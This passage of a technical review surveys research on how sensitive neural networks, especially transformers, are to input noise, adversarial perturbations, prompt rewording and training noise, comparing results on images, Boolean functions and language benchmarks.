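The gap also depends on where the noise goes. When Vasudeva and colleagues added weaker noise to the whole picture, ResNet-18 changed its label 1.7 per cent of the time and ViT-small 0.8 per cent. The ratio between the two rates fell from about 17 to about 2. They prefer noise in one patch because it separates transformers from other networks more clearly. That is a good reason for comparing designs, but noise from a poor camera covers the whole picture, so the smaller gap is more relevant there.

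The text experiments compared LSTMs with RoBERTa, a transformer, by adding noise to the embedding of one token at a time. Both models were trained from scratch to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning (MRPC) and whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates (QQP). On MRPC, the sensitivity was 0.15 for the LSTM and 0.002 for RoBERTa. On QQP, it was 0.09 for the LSTM and 0.03 for RoBERTa.

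This noise nearly drowned out the token, because its standard deviation was almost 4, while layer norm had scaled the entries of each embedding to a spread of about 1. The test therefore measures whether a network can do without any one token, more than whether it tolerates a slight disturbance. Weaker noise, with a standard deviation of 2, gave similar results.

Low sensitivity differs from relying on few inputs. Vasudeva and colleagues showed this with a one-layer attention network and artificial strings that contained two clues to the label: a token that always matched the label, and a majority vote among common tokens.

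When a string had three copies of the telltale token and a vote of three to two, the network relied on the telltale token. Changing one copy leaves two others, whereas changing one vote can reverse the majority. When a string had only one telltale token and a vote of twelve to five, the network relied on the vote, which no single change could reverse. In both cases, the network used the clue that made its output less sensitive to changing one token.

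### Random corruptions and deliberate attacks

Vasudeva and colleagues then tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same test pictures with 14 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and simulated weather. The two vision transformers were more accurate than ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on almost all 14 kinds. Noise also defines the sensitivity measure, so better accuracy under noise is unsurprising, and the weather results are more informative.

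The comparison doesn't isolate sensitivity, because the networks differ in other ways. For example, ResNet and DenseNet normally contain batch norm, which lowered accuracy under noise in Galloway and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10.

To keep the design fixed, Vasudeva and colleagues retrained ViT-small with two methods that directly lower sensitivity. One adds noisy copies of the training images with their original labels. The other adds noise to a randomly chosen patch and penalizes the squared change in the network's outputs. Both methods reduced sensitivity and raised accuracy on images with various corruptions, most clearly noise and blur.

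This is stronger evidence that lower sensitivity helps, although a network trained on noise may simply learn to handle noise. The improvement on blurred pictures is harder to explain that way, because blur removes fine detail and noise adds it.

All these corruptions are random or fixed in advance. Under deliberate attack, most of the transformers' advantage disappears. In 2021, Bai and colleagues trained a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 of similar size with the same recipe. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), the two were indistinguishable under adversarial attack, but the transformer was still better on corrupted and unusual pictures. A review, *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), attributes early reports of robust transformers to unfair comparisons between large pretrained transformers and smaller convolutional networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial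 Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites another study in which ordinary training gave transformers no consistent advantage under attack.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) shows how the strength of an attack affects the accuracy of networks that learned from unlabelled pictures by one of two methods, DINO or MoCo v3. The table gives their accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, under a mild and a harsh version of the same attack, projected gradient descent.

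| Training method | Network | Mild attack | Harsh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | vision transformer | 57.9 | 8.6 |
| DINO | ResNet | 25.7 | 0.2 |
| MoCo v3 | vision transformer | 45.1 | 1.1 |
| MoCo v3 | ResNet | 42.4 | 1.1 |

With DINO, the transformer was much more accurate than the other network under the mild attack and kept a little accuracy under the harsh one, while with MoCo v3 the two networks were nearly equal throughout. Another attack reduced the accuracy of every network in the comparison to zero.

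Adversarial training may favour transformers. *EasyRobust* (2025), which compares networks trained on attacked ImageNet pictures, finds transformers ahead of convolutional networks under AutoAttack.

Some image changes harm vision transformers more than convolutional networks. An image can be written as a sum of waves, and shifting a wave slightly changes its phase. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* reports that imperceptible phase changes greatly reduced the accuracy of vision transformers but left convolutional networks relatively stable. Such a change can affect every patch of the image at once, so a test that disturbs one patch at a time could easily miss the weakness.

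### Matching an input change with a weight change

The tests so far perturb inputs, while Hahn and Rofin's theorem perturbs weights. In a linear model, one kind of change can always stand in for the other. Let the output be θ·x, the sum of the products of the weights θ and the inputs x. If the input changes by Δx, the output changes by θ·Δx. Vasudeva and colleagues point out that the following change to the weights has the same effect:

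Δθ = (θ·Δx / ‖x‖²) x

To check this, multiply Δθ by x. Since x·x = ‖x‖², the result is θ·Δx, so

θ·(x + Δx) = (θ + Δθ)·x

With weights (3, 1) and input (1, 2), the output is 5. Adding 0.1 to the first input raises the output to 5.3. The formula gives a weight change of (0.06, 0.12), and the new weights (3.06, 1.12) also produce 5.3 from the original input.

The match holds for one input at a time. The input (2, −1) also gives an output of 5, and adding 0.1 to its first entry again raises the output to 5.3. But the new weights still give 5 for the unchanged input (2, −1), because the weight change is perpendicular to it.

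The input change and the matching weight change may also differ greatly in absolute size. In the earlier example with a weight of 100 and an input of 0.01, adding 0.01 to the input doubles the output, and so does adding 100 to the weight. The two changes are equal in relative size, since each doubles the number it is added to. The matching weight change is never larger relative to the weights than the input change is relative to the input.

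The connection between sensitivity to inputs and sensitivity to weights is weaker still for random noise. In a linear model with weights θ and input x, adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to every input changes the output by about σ‖θ‖, while adding it to every weight changes the output by about σ‖x‖. Halving all the weights therefore halves the response to noisy inputs but leaves the response to noisy weights unchanged, so the model becomes less sensitive to its inputs without becoming flatter. The two sensitivities are more closely linked in a deep network, because each layer's weights set the size of the activations that the next layer's weights multiply.

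Experiments are needed to show whether input sensitivity and brittleness fall together in a trained transformer. Vasudeva and colleagues trained ViT-small on CIFAR-10 with and without a penalty on sensitivity, then added random noise to the weights.

| Training | Average change in output | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 53 per cent |
| With penalty on sensitivity | 9.0 | 40 per cent |

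The less sensitive network was flatter by both measures. The average change in output fell by more than three-quarters, but the share of changed predictions fell by only a quarter. This difference may be because a network can reduce the penalty by shrinking all its outputs, which makes every change in output smaller. Shrinking doesn't alter any label, so the share of changed predictions is the safer measure.

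The result is consistent with Hahn and Rofin's theorem, but it comes from one small network and one dataset. Vasudeva and colleagues also note, citing 2023 work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, that a flatter network doesn't always do better on new data. Rescaling a network's layers can also change its sharpness without changing the function it computes.

### Which language tasks are sensitive

A network's sensitivity should be judged against the sensitivity of its task. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) estimates the sensitivity of language tasks by replacing words with plausible alternatives and checking whether the correct label would change.

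The replacement words have to be plausible because words depend on each other. In the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the other adjectives make a positive word likely in place of "gorgeous", and none of the ten replacements that a language model proposed changed the label. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", both "honest" and "bleak" could replace "funny", and some replacements changed the label.

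Changing the meaning can also require replacing several words together. Hahn and colleagues therefore divide a sentence into separate blocks, measure how much the label varies when each block alone is replaced, and add up the results. With labels coded as −1 and 1, the measure is

block sensitivity = the largest possible sum, over separate blocks, of the variance of the label when that block is replaced

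For random bits, replacing one bit of a PARITY string gives an output variance of 1, so the sum over all n bits is n, as with ordinary sensitivity. The sentence about the seductive film has a block sensitivity of 0.93, and the one about the painfully funny film has 1.88.

Hahn and colleagues prove that simple methods can't reach high values. If a classifier represents every window of k words by a vector of length at most C, averages the vectors, and applies a final step with Lipschitz constant L, its block sensitivity is at most

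2L²C²k²

whatever the length of the text. The reason is that replacing a small block barely moves the average, while large blocks leave room for only a few others. A method of this kind needs wider windows, larger vectors or a steeper final step to compute a more sensitive function.

They estimated the sensitivity of 15 tasks, using a fine-tuned RoBERTa to label the altered texts. Judging whether a review is positive had low sensitivity. Three tasks that require reasoning had the highest: MRPC; RTE, which asks whether a passage implies a statement; and a test of what a pronoun refers to. In one RTE example, a passage about Steve Jobs resigning from Apple implies that he worked there. Five separate changes could break the implication, such as replacing Jobs with another person or Apple with Google in the statement.

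They then compared each task's sensitivity with how much three models improved on always giving the most common label.

| Model | Correlation between sensitivity and improvement |
|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.71 |
| LSTM without pretraining | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa, pretrained | −0.05 |

The simple models failed on sensitive tasks, but RoBERTa did not. Hahn and colleagues suggest that a network learns sensitive operations during pretraining that are useful throughout language, so a simple classifier on top is enough. In judging film reviews, however, even RoBERTa made more mistakes on sensitive examples, which tended to be reviews that mixed praise and criticism.

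RoBERTa supplied the labels, so the high values for reasoning tasks could have reflected its own brittleness. Hahn and colleagues tested this by asking people to label altered texts from RTE and the film reviews. Estimates based on the human labels correlated with RoBERTa's at 0.85 for the reviews and 0.91 for RTE, and RTE remained the more sensitive task. In another test, people tried to reverse a text's label by rewriting separate parts of it, and they found more parts where this worked in RTE than in the reviews.

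A network that fails at a sensitive task can look very stable. On RTE, the LSTM did no better than guessing, and its estimated sensitivity was about 0.5 for every example. This matters for the MRPC comparison by Vasudeva and colleagues because it gave the LSTM and RoBERTa the same number of layers but did not match their accuracy. If a pair of sentences has 50 tokens, RoBERTa's value of 0.002 means that, when noise is added to one token at a time, an average of 0.1 tokens per pair change the answer. That is surprisingly few for one of the most sensitive tasks. A network that had learned only to give the same answer to nearly every pair would score equally low.

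### A few influential tokens

Average sensitivity also doesn't show how influence is distributed over a text. For strings of 101 bits, MAJORITY and the parity of any eight bits both have an average sensitivity of about 8, but MAJORITY depends slightly on every bit, while the parity depends entirely on its eight.

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* measures how steeply the outputs of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Google's small Gemma model respond to each token's embedding in texts of 256 tokens. Between 5 and 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. The first and last tokens consistently had the most, though every token had some. The paper uses these results as part of its case against using average sensitivity.

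The paper contrasts this with Friedgut's 1998 theorem that a function with low average sensitivity must agree on most strings with a function of only a few bits. But the number of bits can be exponential in the average sensitivity. Here the paper calculates a limit of 1,024 tokens, which is useless for a text of 256. The comparison makes the result look more surprising than it is, because no more than ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total influence. The lower figure is the informative one, because if five tokens each have at least a tenth, they account for at least half of the total.

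Models easily pass random noise tests when their answers depend on only a few tokens. If five of 256 tokens decide the answer, noise in one randomly chosen token will miss all five 98 per cent of the time, but anyone who knows which five matter can target them.

The paper proposes measuring noise stability instead, which perturbs all inputs together and records how closely the new output agrees with the old. In Fourier terms, this measure gives less weight to larger subsets of inputs, much as the exact noise formula does for Boolean functions. For RoBERTa, it gave an upper limit of 0.02 on the weight of subsets with 15 or more tokens, compared with 0.19 from average sensitivity. The paper also uses noise stability in training. It favors adding noise to all inputs, while Vasudeva and colleagues made the opposite choice, and their CIFAR-10 results show how much the choice can matter.

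### Edits that should not change the answer

Chatbot users cause most of the perturbations in their input, through typing errors and unusual wording. Romanou and colleagues used six multiple-choice tests to evaluate GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two leading commercial models of 2025, and several models with public weights. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in per cent, from the most harmful edit of each kind, averaged over the tests. Padding means extra characters, such as quotation marks, around the question.

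| Model | Typos, spacing and other word edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion weights | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word edits hurt all the models about equally, whatever their size. Paraphrases did little harm, perhaps because another language model wrote them and standardized the wording, but they did hurt GPT-5. Two edits together usually did more harm than either alone, and some pairs lowered the accuracy of a smaller Qwen model by about 45 per cent.

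Letting a model reason in writing helped its accuracy more than its stability. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average loss from three kinds of word edits fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Romanou and colleagues also separate a model's brittleness from the difficulty of the questions. They check whether the model answers each version of a question correctly, then attribute differences between questions to difficulty and differences between versions of the same question to wording. Wording accounted for about half the variation in correctness in most of the public models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones.

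These shares are upper limits, because a model may give different answers to the same prompt by chance. A model that picked one of four options at random for every version would get about a quarter of them right, and on average all its variation would count as caused by the wording. A high share can therefore result from guessing rather than from sensitivity to the edits.

Harmless edits also affect performance in other tests, but the models that appear brittle differ between tests. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) finds that random changes to prompts lowered accuracy in all seven models it tested. The drop was 6.9 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 35.7 per cent for Gemma-2-2B. But *LANTERN* (2026), which used different edits and tests, gives Gemma-2-2B as its example of a resilient model and finds no clear link between size and robustness. Brittleness seems to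 depend on the combination of model, task and edit, so a single score for a model can be misleading.

The kind of rewording also affects how much a model's score changes. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), replacing words with synonyms changed the language model Mistral-Large's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 9.4 points, while rearranging the grammar changed it by 2.0 points.

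A synonym can shift the meaning slightly, so some of these losses may be reasonable responses. For *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage, clinicians reviewed patients' messages that had been rewritten in a different tone. The study excluded every case in which they thought the rewriting changed the medical meaning. In the remaining cases, colourful language reduced a Qwen model's accuracy on one task from 78.5 to 67.1 per cent, and an uncertain tone reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on another from 96.0 to 86.6 per cent.

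*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reviews several studies in which adding irrelevant numbers to a mathematics problem made language models less reliable.

### Edits that should change the answer

When an edit changes the correct answer, stability is a fault. The programming problems of Ismailov and Asanova show how far models can ignore a prompt. They deleted more and more of each problem's description until, by their account, only a tenth remained. The models still produced programs that passed the original tests 85 per cent of the time. (One description of the method implies that about a third of the text remained.)

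This is partly because the function's name often describes the task. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the name with a neutral word, the median pass rate on the shortened problems fell to 65 per cent. The models had apparently recognized well-known problems and supplied the usual solutions. Hiding the name also made them less likely to return the old solution after a decisive word had changed; the median pass rate on the original tests fell from 46 to 34 per cent. Versions of the models designed for reasoning were no better at detecting changed words.

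Changing the numbers in a word problem changes the answer, but a model that can do the arithmetic should be just as accurate. In 2025, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 language models on GSM-Symbolic, a set of 100 school mathematics problems, each rewritten 50 times with new names and numbers. All the models did worse on the new versions, which the researchers took as evidence of limited reasoning.

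Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the models, all with public weights. They accounted for the fact that 50 versions of one problem are not independent of each other. The change in accuracy was then statistically significant for only 8 models, even before correcting for the number of models tested.

They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals. After they adjusted for this, the effect was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, it was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, which included asking for a short computer program instead of a written solution. The cause was arithmetic errors in some models and matching numbers to the wrong objects in others. The new study left out OpenAI's models, so it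 provides little evidence about the strongest systems.

### Whether sensitive tasks cause more failures

None of these prompt studies measured the block sensitivity of its questions, so they can't show directly whether failures rise with it. The results of Romanou and colleagues allow an indirect check. LogiQA and MathQA are probably sensitive tasks, because many small changes to a logic or mathematics question would change its answer. Yet most of the variation on both came from the difficulty of the questions, while wording accounted for more than half on MMLU and on GPQA, a test of advanced science. If sensitive tasks made models brittle, we would expect wording to matter more on LogiQA and MathQA, although the share of variation due to wording doesn't measure the number of failures.

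Long calculations are a more plausible case, because each step uses the result of the one before, so a single error can change the final answer. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that planting a mathematical error in a model's written reasoning reduced accuracy by 18 per cent on average, but by only 7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 3 per cent for a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, carried the wrong number through to its answer. All the models were given the same problems, so the sensitivity of the task can't explain the differences between them. The stronger models were evidently better at recovering from the error.

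Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, tested sensitivity as an explanation more directly. The task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several arms of connected points lead out from a centre. A transformer receives a shuffled list of the connections and the point at the end of one arm, and has to list the points along that arm, starting from the centre. Small transformers trained in the usual way do no better than choosing an arm at random.

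Frydenlund suggested that the star task is hard because the answer depends on a single token, the name of the end point. This alone wouldn't make the task as sensitive as PARITY, since FIRST also depends on one token and is easy to learn. But other researchers have shown that PARITY can be written as a version of the star task, which makes the idea more plausible.

If the suggestion were right, naming several points on the correct arm during training should help, because the answer would no longer depend on one token. This did help on small networks of points, but naming one point, chosen at random from the arm, worked better, even though the answer again depended on a single token. Frydenlund attributes this to points near the centre, which turn the task into a shorter one that the transformer can learn first and then extend. The extra points may also have acted as noise, so Frydenlund considers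 the test inconclusive and sensitivity still a possible cause.

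## What lower sensitivity gains and what it costs

### Splitting a sensitive function into steps

Transformers can compute PARITY easily if they write out intermediate results in what researchers call a scratchpad, as Anil and colleagues reported in 2022. For the string 10110, the network writes the running parity after each bit (odd, odd, even, odd, odd), and the last entry is the answer.

Hahn and Rofin explain the benefit in terms of sensitivity. Each step depends on only two symbols, the current bit and the previous running parity, so its average sensitivity is 2 for strings of any length. Computing the parity of n bits in a single pass has a sensitivity of n. They prove a similar result for every finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For a machine with 1,000 states that reads 26 letters, 10 bits can encode the state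 and 5 the letter, so no step can have a sensitivity above 15, however long the text is.

Their sharpness theorem therefore sets no minimum sharpness for a network that works in steps. To check this, they trained a small transformer with one part that reads the string and another that writes the running parities. Its sharpness stayed low up to about 300 bits and showed no clear increase with length. Without a scratchpad, sharpness was already near 1 at 30 bits. The trends clearly differ, although the levels aren't strictly comparable because the two sets of networks differed in size and design.

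Earlier theories of what transformers can compute didn't account for this contrast, because they made both versions look easy.

With a scratchpad, the network has to run once for every bit, and at each step its attention has to find the right bit among n. The calculation as a whole still computes PARITY, so one flipped bit still reverses the final answer, and noisy inputs do as much harm as before.

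A mistake in one step does the same damage as a flipped bit, because it reverses every later running parity. The next step can't detect the mistake from the running parity alone, since "odd" and "even" are both possible after any bit. As with flipped bits, two mistakes cancel. If each of 300 steps independently goes wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, the chance of a wrong answer is

½(1 − 0.998³⁰⁰) ≈ 0.23

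To bring this below 1 per cent, the network would have to make no more than about one mistake in 30,000 steps. Splitting the computation makes PARITY much easier to learn, but each step must be very reliable.

### Learning from noisy inputs

Noise can also affect a network's training data. Peters and colleagues drew random strings, labelled them correctly, and then flipped each bit with probability p. They trained networks on the noisy strings with the original labels and tested the networks on clean strings.

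Researchers trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs on each function at each noise level, varying the starting weights and settings. Three of the functions were majority votes among 5 of 20 bits, 5 of 40 bits and 3 of 50 bits. On these functions, at moderate noise levels, the median transformer was more accurate than the best LSTM and came close to the highest possible accuracy. The parity of 4 out of 20 bits was harder to learn, and many models of both types failed. Some transformers learned it from noisy strings, but the LSTMs almost never did.

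For parity and odd-sized majority votes, the best guess about a string's original label is the function's value on the noisy string, provided the noise flips fewer than half the bits on average. Weinberger and Shayevitz described this special property in 2018. For the parity of four bits, when each bit has a 10 per cent chance of flipping, this guess is right 70 per cent of the time, and no other rule does better. A network that makes as few errors as possible on noisy strings can therefore learn the true function.

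Most functions lack this property. Suppose the correct output is "yes" when at least two of four bits are 1s, and noise flips each bit with 32 per cent probability. If the noisy string has exactly one 1, there is a 54 per cent chance that the original had at least two. The best guess is therefore "yes", although the true function outputs "no" for a clean string with one 1. The best predictor for noisy strings outputs "yes" unless all four bits are 0s. Its average sensitivity is 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the true function.

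### Why the best predictor is usually less sensitive

The best predictor weights every clean string that could have produced the noisy one by its probability, then outputs the more likely label. As a result, a string whose label differs from those of nearby strings tends to be given their label instead.

The Fourier expansion shows the same effect. Averaging over the noise multiplies the coefficient of a subset of k bits by (1 − 2p)ᵏ, and the best predictor takes the sign of the resulting sum. With 20 per cent noise, the coefficient of a single bit shrinks to 60 per cent of its original size, and that of a five-bit parity to 8 per cent. The terms that contribute most to sensitivity therefore shrink the most.

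For a random function of many bits, Peters and colleagues derive the expected average sensitivity of the best predictor:

(n/π) · arccos(2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²))

At 20 per cent noise this is about 0.34n, compared with 0.5n for the random function itself.

The best predictor was never more sensitive than the true function in checks of functions of up to four bits, or of several million random functions of five to eight bits. But there are exceptions, such as a weighted vote among six bits when noise flips 40 per cent of them. Noise that tends to flip certain bits together could also make the best predictor more sensitive.

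### When a low-sensitivity bias misleads

Peters and colleagues then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions, each depending on only some of ten input bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings, with little overfitting, but generally failed to learn the true function. They succeeded only when the best predictor for noisy strings was nearly the same as the true function. The larger the difference in sensitivity between the two, the worse the transformers did on clean strings.

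This result doesn't show that the low-sensitivity bias caused the failures. The best predictor makes fewer errors on noisy data, so training should favour it even in a network with no bias towards simple functions.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked for a function that was almost as accurate on noisy strings as the best predictor, but more sensitive. They chose one that answers "yes" when three or four of eight bits are ones. With 20 per cent noise, the best predictor also answers "yes" when two bits are ones. The table compares the two functions by direct calculation.

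| Function | Answers "yes" for | Average sensitivity | Accuracy on noisy strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 3 or 4 ones | 3.5 | 62.0 per cent |
| Best predictor | 2, 3 or 4 ones | 2.6 | 62.4 per cent |

The transformers moved towards the less sensitive function, which is wrong on 11 per cent of clean strings. The LSTMs also failed, but they did so by memorizing the training data. The less sensitive function still has a small advantage in accuracy, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the transformers' bias.

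Stronger evidence for the bias comes from changing the loss. The researchers subtracted the network's average sensitivity, multiplied by a positive number λ, from the loss, so higher sensitivity reduced it. In their abstract, they describe this as a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula penalizes low sensitivity. Transformers could learn the true function with λ around 1, but only a narrow range of values worked.

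The same change didn't fix the failure on the four-bit vote with 32 per cent noise, where the best predictor's advantage on noisy strings is about 2.2 percentage points. The transformers typically failed at many values of λ. A preference for sensitive functions is not enough when noisy data clearly favour the wrong function.

These failures occur only when there is a lot of noise. When noise flipped fewer than about 10 per cent of the bits, the best predictor for functions of this size was usually the true function. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that natural data may not be noisy enough to cause the same problem.

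### Rewarding stable outputs

Training methods more often try to lower sensitivity. In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida reward a network for giving similar outputs before and after noise. For each training input X, they create a noisy copy Y by keeping each symbol with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and otherwise replacing it with a random one. They run the network on both and add this term to the loss:

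−γ · Σ (probability of answer i given X) · (probability of answer i given Y)

The sum covers all possible answers, and γ sets the strength of the reward. The sum is 1 if the network gives the same answer a probability of 1 both times, and 0 if it gives a probability of 1 to a different answer each time. If it gives each of two answers a probability of ½ both times, the sum is only ½, so the term rewards confidence as well as stability. Computing the term requires one extra run of the network on each training input.

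The researchers tested it on two tasks that show grokking, in which a network makes little progress on new examples for a long time and then improves suddenly. One task was computing the parity of two or three bits in strings of 10 to 100 bits, with some training labels reversed. The other was modular addition, here adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113.

For modular addition, the extra term cut training from about 4,500 steps to 3,300, or 27 per cent fewer steps. The paper reports this as a 36 per cent increase in speed, and reports a similar speed-up of about 35 per cent for sparse parity.

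In a test of predicting the next token in Wikipedia articles, a network trained with the extra term reached 70 per cent accuracy within 1,000 steps, compared with 4,000 without it. The network had only four layers and a vocabulary of 500 tokens, and it was trained on only 1,000 passages of 20 tokens each. The best results also required a search over γ and ρ, so the speedup may not carry over to ordinary language models.

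None of these experiments measured accuracy on corrupted or adversarial inputs. In the language test, the network's outputs remained stable under noise, but the extra term rewards stability, and stable outputs can still be wrong. The image experiments by Vasudeva and colleagues are better evidence that lowering sensitivity helps, because they measured accuracy on corrupted images.

The method speeds up learning on modular addition, which the paper calls unexpected. At the setting used, the noise replaces at least one of the two numbers about 61 per cent of the time, and this almost always changes the correct answer. The extra term therefore often rewards the network for giving the same answer when it is no longer correct. The main loss evidently outweighed this pressure.

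Sparse parity creates a similar conflict. A mild reward for stability sped up learning, but the network had to become more sensitive to learn the function. When it trained without the reward, its outputs were very stable at first and became less stable as it learned. Their stability began to fall well before the error on new strings did.

### Ignoring changes that matter

A network can also be too insensitive to changes that alter the correct answer. Jacobsen and colleagues showed this with an image classifier that they could run backwards, because it turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information. Only a few of these numbers, the scores for the possible labels, determine which label the classifier gives.

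The researchers combined the label scores from one picture with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new picture. It looked like the second picture but had exactly the first picture's label scores. This method could give almost any picture any set of scores. On ImageNet, all 1,000 probabilities stayed the same while the visible object changed completely.

The classifier's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5 per cent, similar to that of several standard networks. A search for matching pictures produced the same kind of failure in ResNet152, a standard classifier that can't run backwards, although the scores matched only approximately.

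Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem partly to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It rewards a network for predicting the training labels but not for using all the evidence in the picture, so the network can ignore other clues when one is enough to predict the label.

They tested this by adding an easy clue to MNIST digits. In one version, the position of a single added pixel revealed the digit. In another, each digit had its own type of background texture. The networks made almost no errors on pictures with these clues. The researchers then removed the pixel or assigned the textures at random. The table shows the resulting error rates in per cent.

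| Clue in training | ResNet | Reversible network | Reversible network, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 73.8 | 57.1 | 34.7 |
| Background texture | 87.8 | 73.7 | 60.0 |

The new loss includes a second classifier trained to identify the digit from the ignored numbers. The main network is trained to make this impossible, which forces information about the digit into the scores. This reduced the errors substantially, but the rates remained high. All these networks had ordinary training, so a network can become excessively insensitive without any attempt to make it robust.

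### When robustness training makes the problem worse

Training for robustness can increase this insensitivity. Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to resist small input changes were more likely than undefended ones to miss changes in the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues developed the argument and tested it with human judges.

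Robustness training usually trains a network to keep its label for every change up to some size ε. But the size of a change is a poor measure of how much it alters what the image shows. Replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple can be a change of the same size as adding random noise that a person can't see. If ε is large enough to include the noise, it also includes the pineapple, and the network learns to keep the label "goldfinch". If ε is smaller, the training no longer guarantees that the network will ignore the noise.

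If a network's answer never changes when one bit flips, it must give the same answer to every string, because flipping bits one at a time can turn any string into any other. Such a network is wrong about PARITY on half of the strings. For MAJORITY, ignoring a single flip is correct on most strings but can be wrong when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal.

A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as labelling the pictures correctly. With a perfect measure, pictures with the same correct label would always be closer together than pictures with different labels, so a program could label any picture by copying its nearest labelled neighbour.

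They tested the argument on MNIST by altering digits until people saw a different number. For each digit, a program searched the training pictures, allowing small shifts and rotations, for a similar picture of a different digit, then made the original look more like it. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70 per cent of the human judges agreed on a new label. The program succeeded for 55 of 100 digits when it could change a few pixels by any amount. When it could change every pixel, it succeeded for 21 digits with a limit of 0.3 per pixel and 37 with a limit of 0.4. One of the researchers did better by hand, changing the label of 88 per cent of digits within the 0.4 limit.

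The next table shows the percentage of successfully altered digits that each of two networks gave the new label people chose. The second network had adversarial training against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

| Change to the digit | Undefended | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, any amount | 80 | 56 |
| Every pixel, up to 0.3 | 33 | 0 |
| Every pixel, up to 0.4 | 51 | 16 |

Only the middle row stays within the limit used in training. The trained network never gave the new label there, as its training encouraged. The number of altered digits was small, but the undefended network did better in all three rows. In further tests, training against larger changes led to lower agreement with people. Even networks trained against changes smaller than 0.1 did worse than the undefended network.

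The problem occurred even in a defence proven to keep the correct original label for at least 87 per cent of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the right label stayed the same. On 100 digits altered by the program, the defence gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with the human judges only 63 per cent of the time (60 per cent in the paper's introduction). On the digits altered by hand, agreement fell to 12 per cent.

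Such networks can still do well on ordinary test digits because the dataset contains clues that are too robust. For instance, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST, where all digits have a standard size and position. Small adjustments to each pixel can't easily change this number, but it doesn't define an 8. A network that relies on it can pass both the ordinary test and the usual robustness test, yet still label an image an 8 after a change turns it into a 3.

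Tramèr and colleagues also shifted and rotated the digits during adversarial training, to discourage networks from using these clues. The networks then agreed with people more often, but still less often than an undefended network did. The researchers expected the same conflict with more complex pictures, but in 2020 no network was robust enough on such pictures to show it clearly.

### Training against both failures

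The conflict partly depends on how a network is trained. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained a network on both ordinary adversarial examples of MNIST digits and digits altered so that people would read them differently. The table shows accuracy in per cent. In the last column, the correct label is the one people would give the altered digit.

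| Training | Unaltered digits | Adversarial examples | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Adversarial examples | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Both kinds together | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

Training on both adversarial examples and relabelled digits recovered more than half of the accuracy lost on relabelled digits, while keeping most of the protection against adversarial examples. But when the researchers finished adversarial training first and then trained only on relabelled digits, accuracy on adversarial examples fell to 52.1 per cent.

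The method also needs people to supply the labels. Rauter and colleagues found that Tramèr and colleagues' program often assigned the wrong label to its own altered digits. When they retrained the ordinary network with the program's labels, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9 per cent. The earlier comparison of networks used human labels, so these errors don't undermine it.

For language models, *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) calls a model fickle if its answer changes when the meaning doesn't, and obstinate if its answer stays the same when the meaning changes. It proposes a training method to reduce both faults. A review, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), still describes a trade-off in which less sensitive models capture fewer of the fine distinctions needed for the highest accuracy. It adds that a model trained to withstand word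 substitutions may remain vulnerable to paraphrases or changed letters.

Another approach is to be more selective about which changes a network should ignore. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022) try to make the network's label change only when a person's would. On CIFAR-10, their method outperformed existing defences against changes of up to 16 steps out of 255 per pixel, and also at the usual limit of 8. Training against large perturbations therefore doesn't require a network to ignore every change within a fixed distance.

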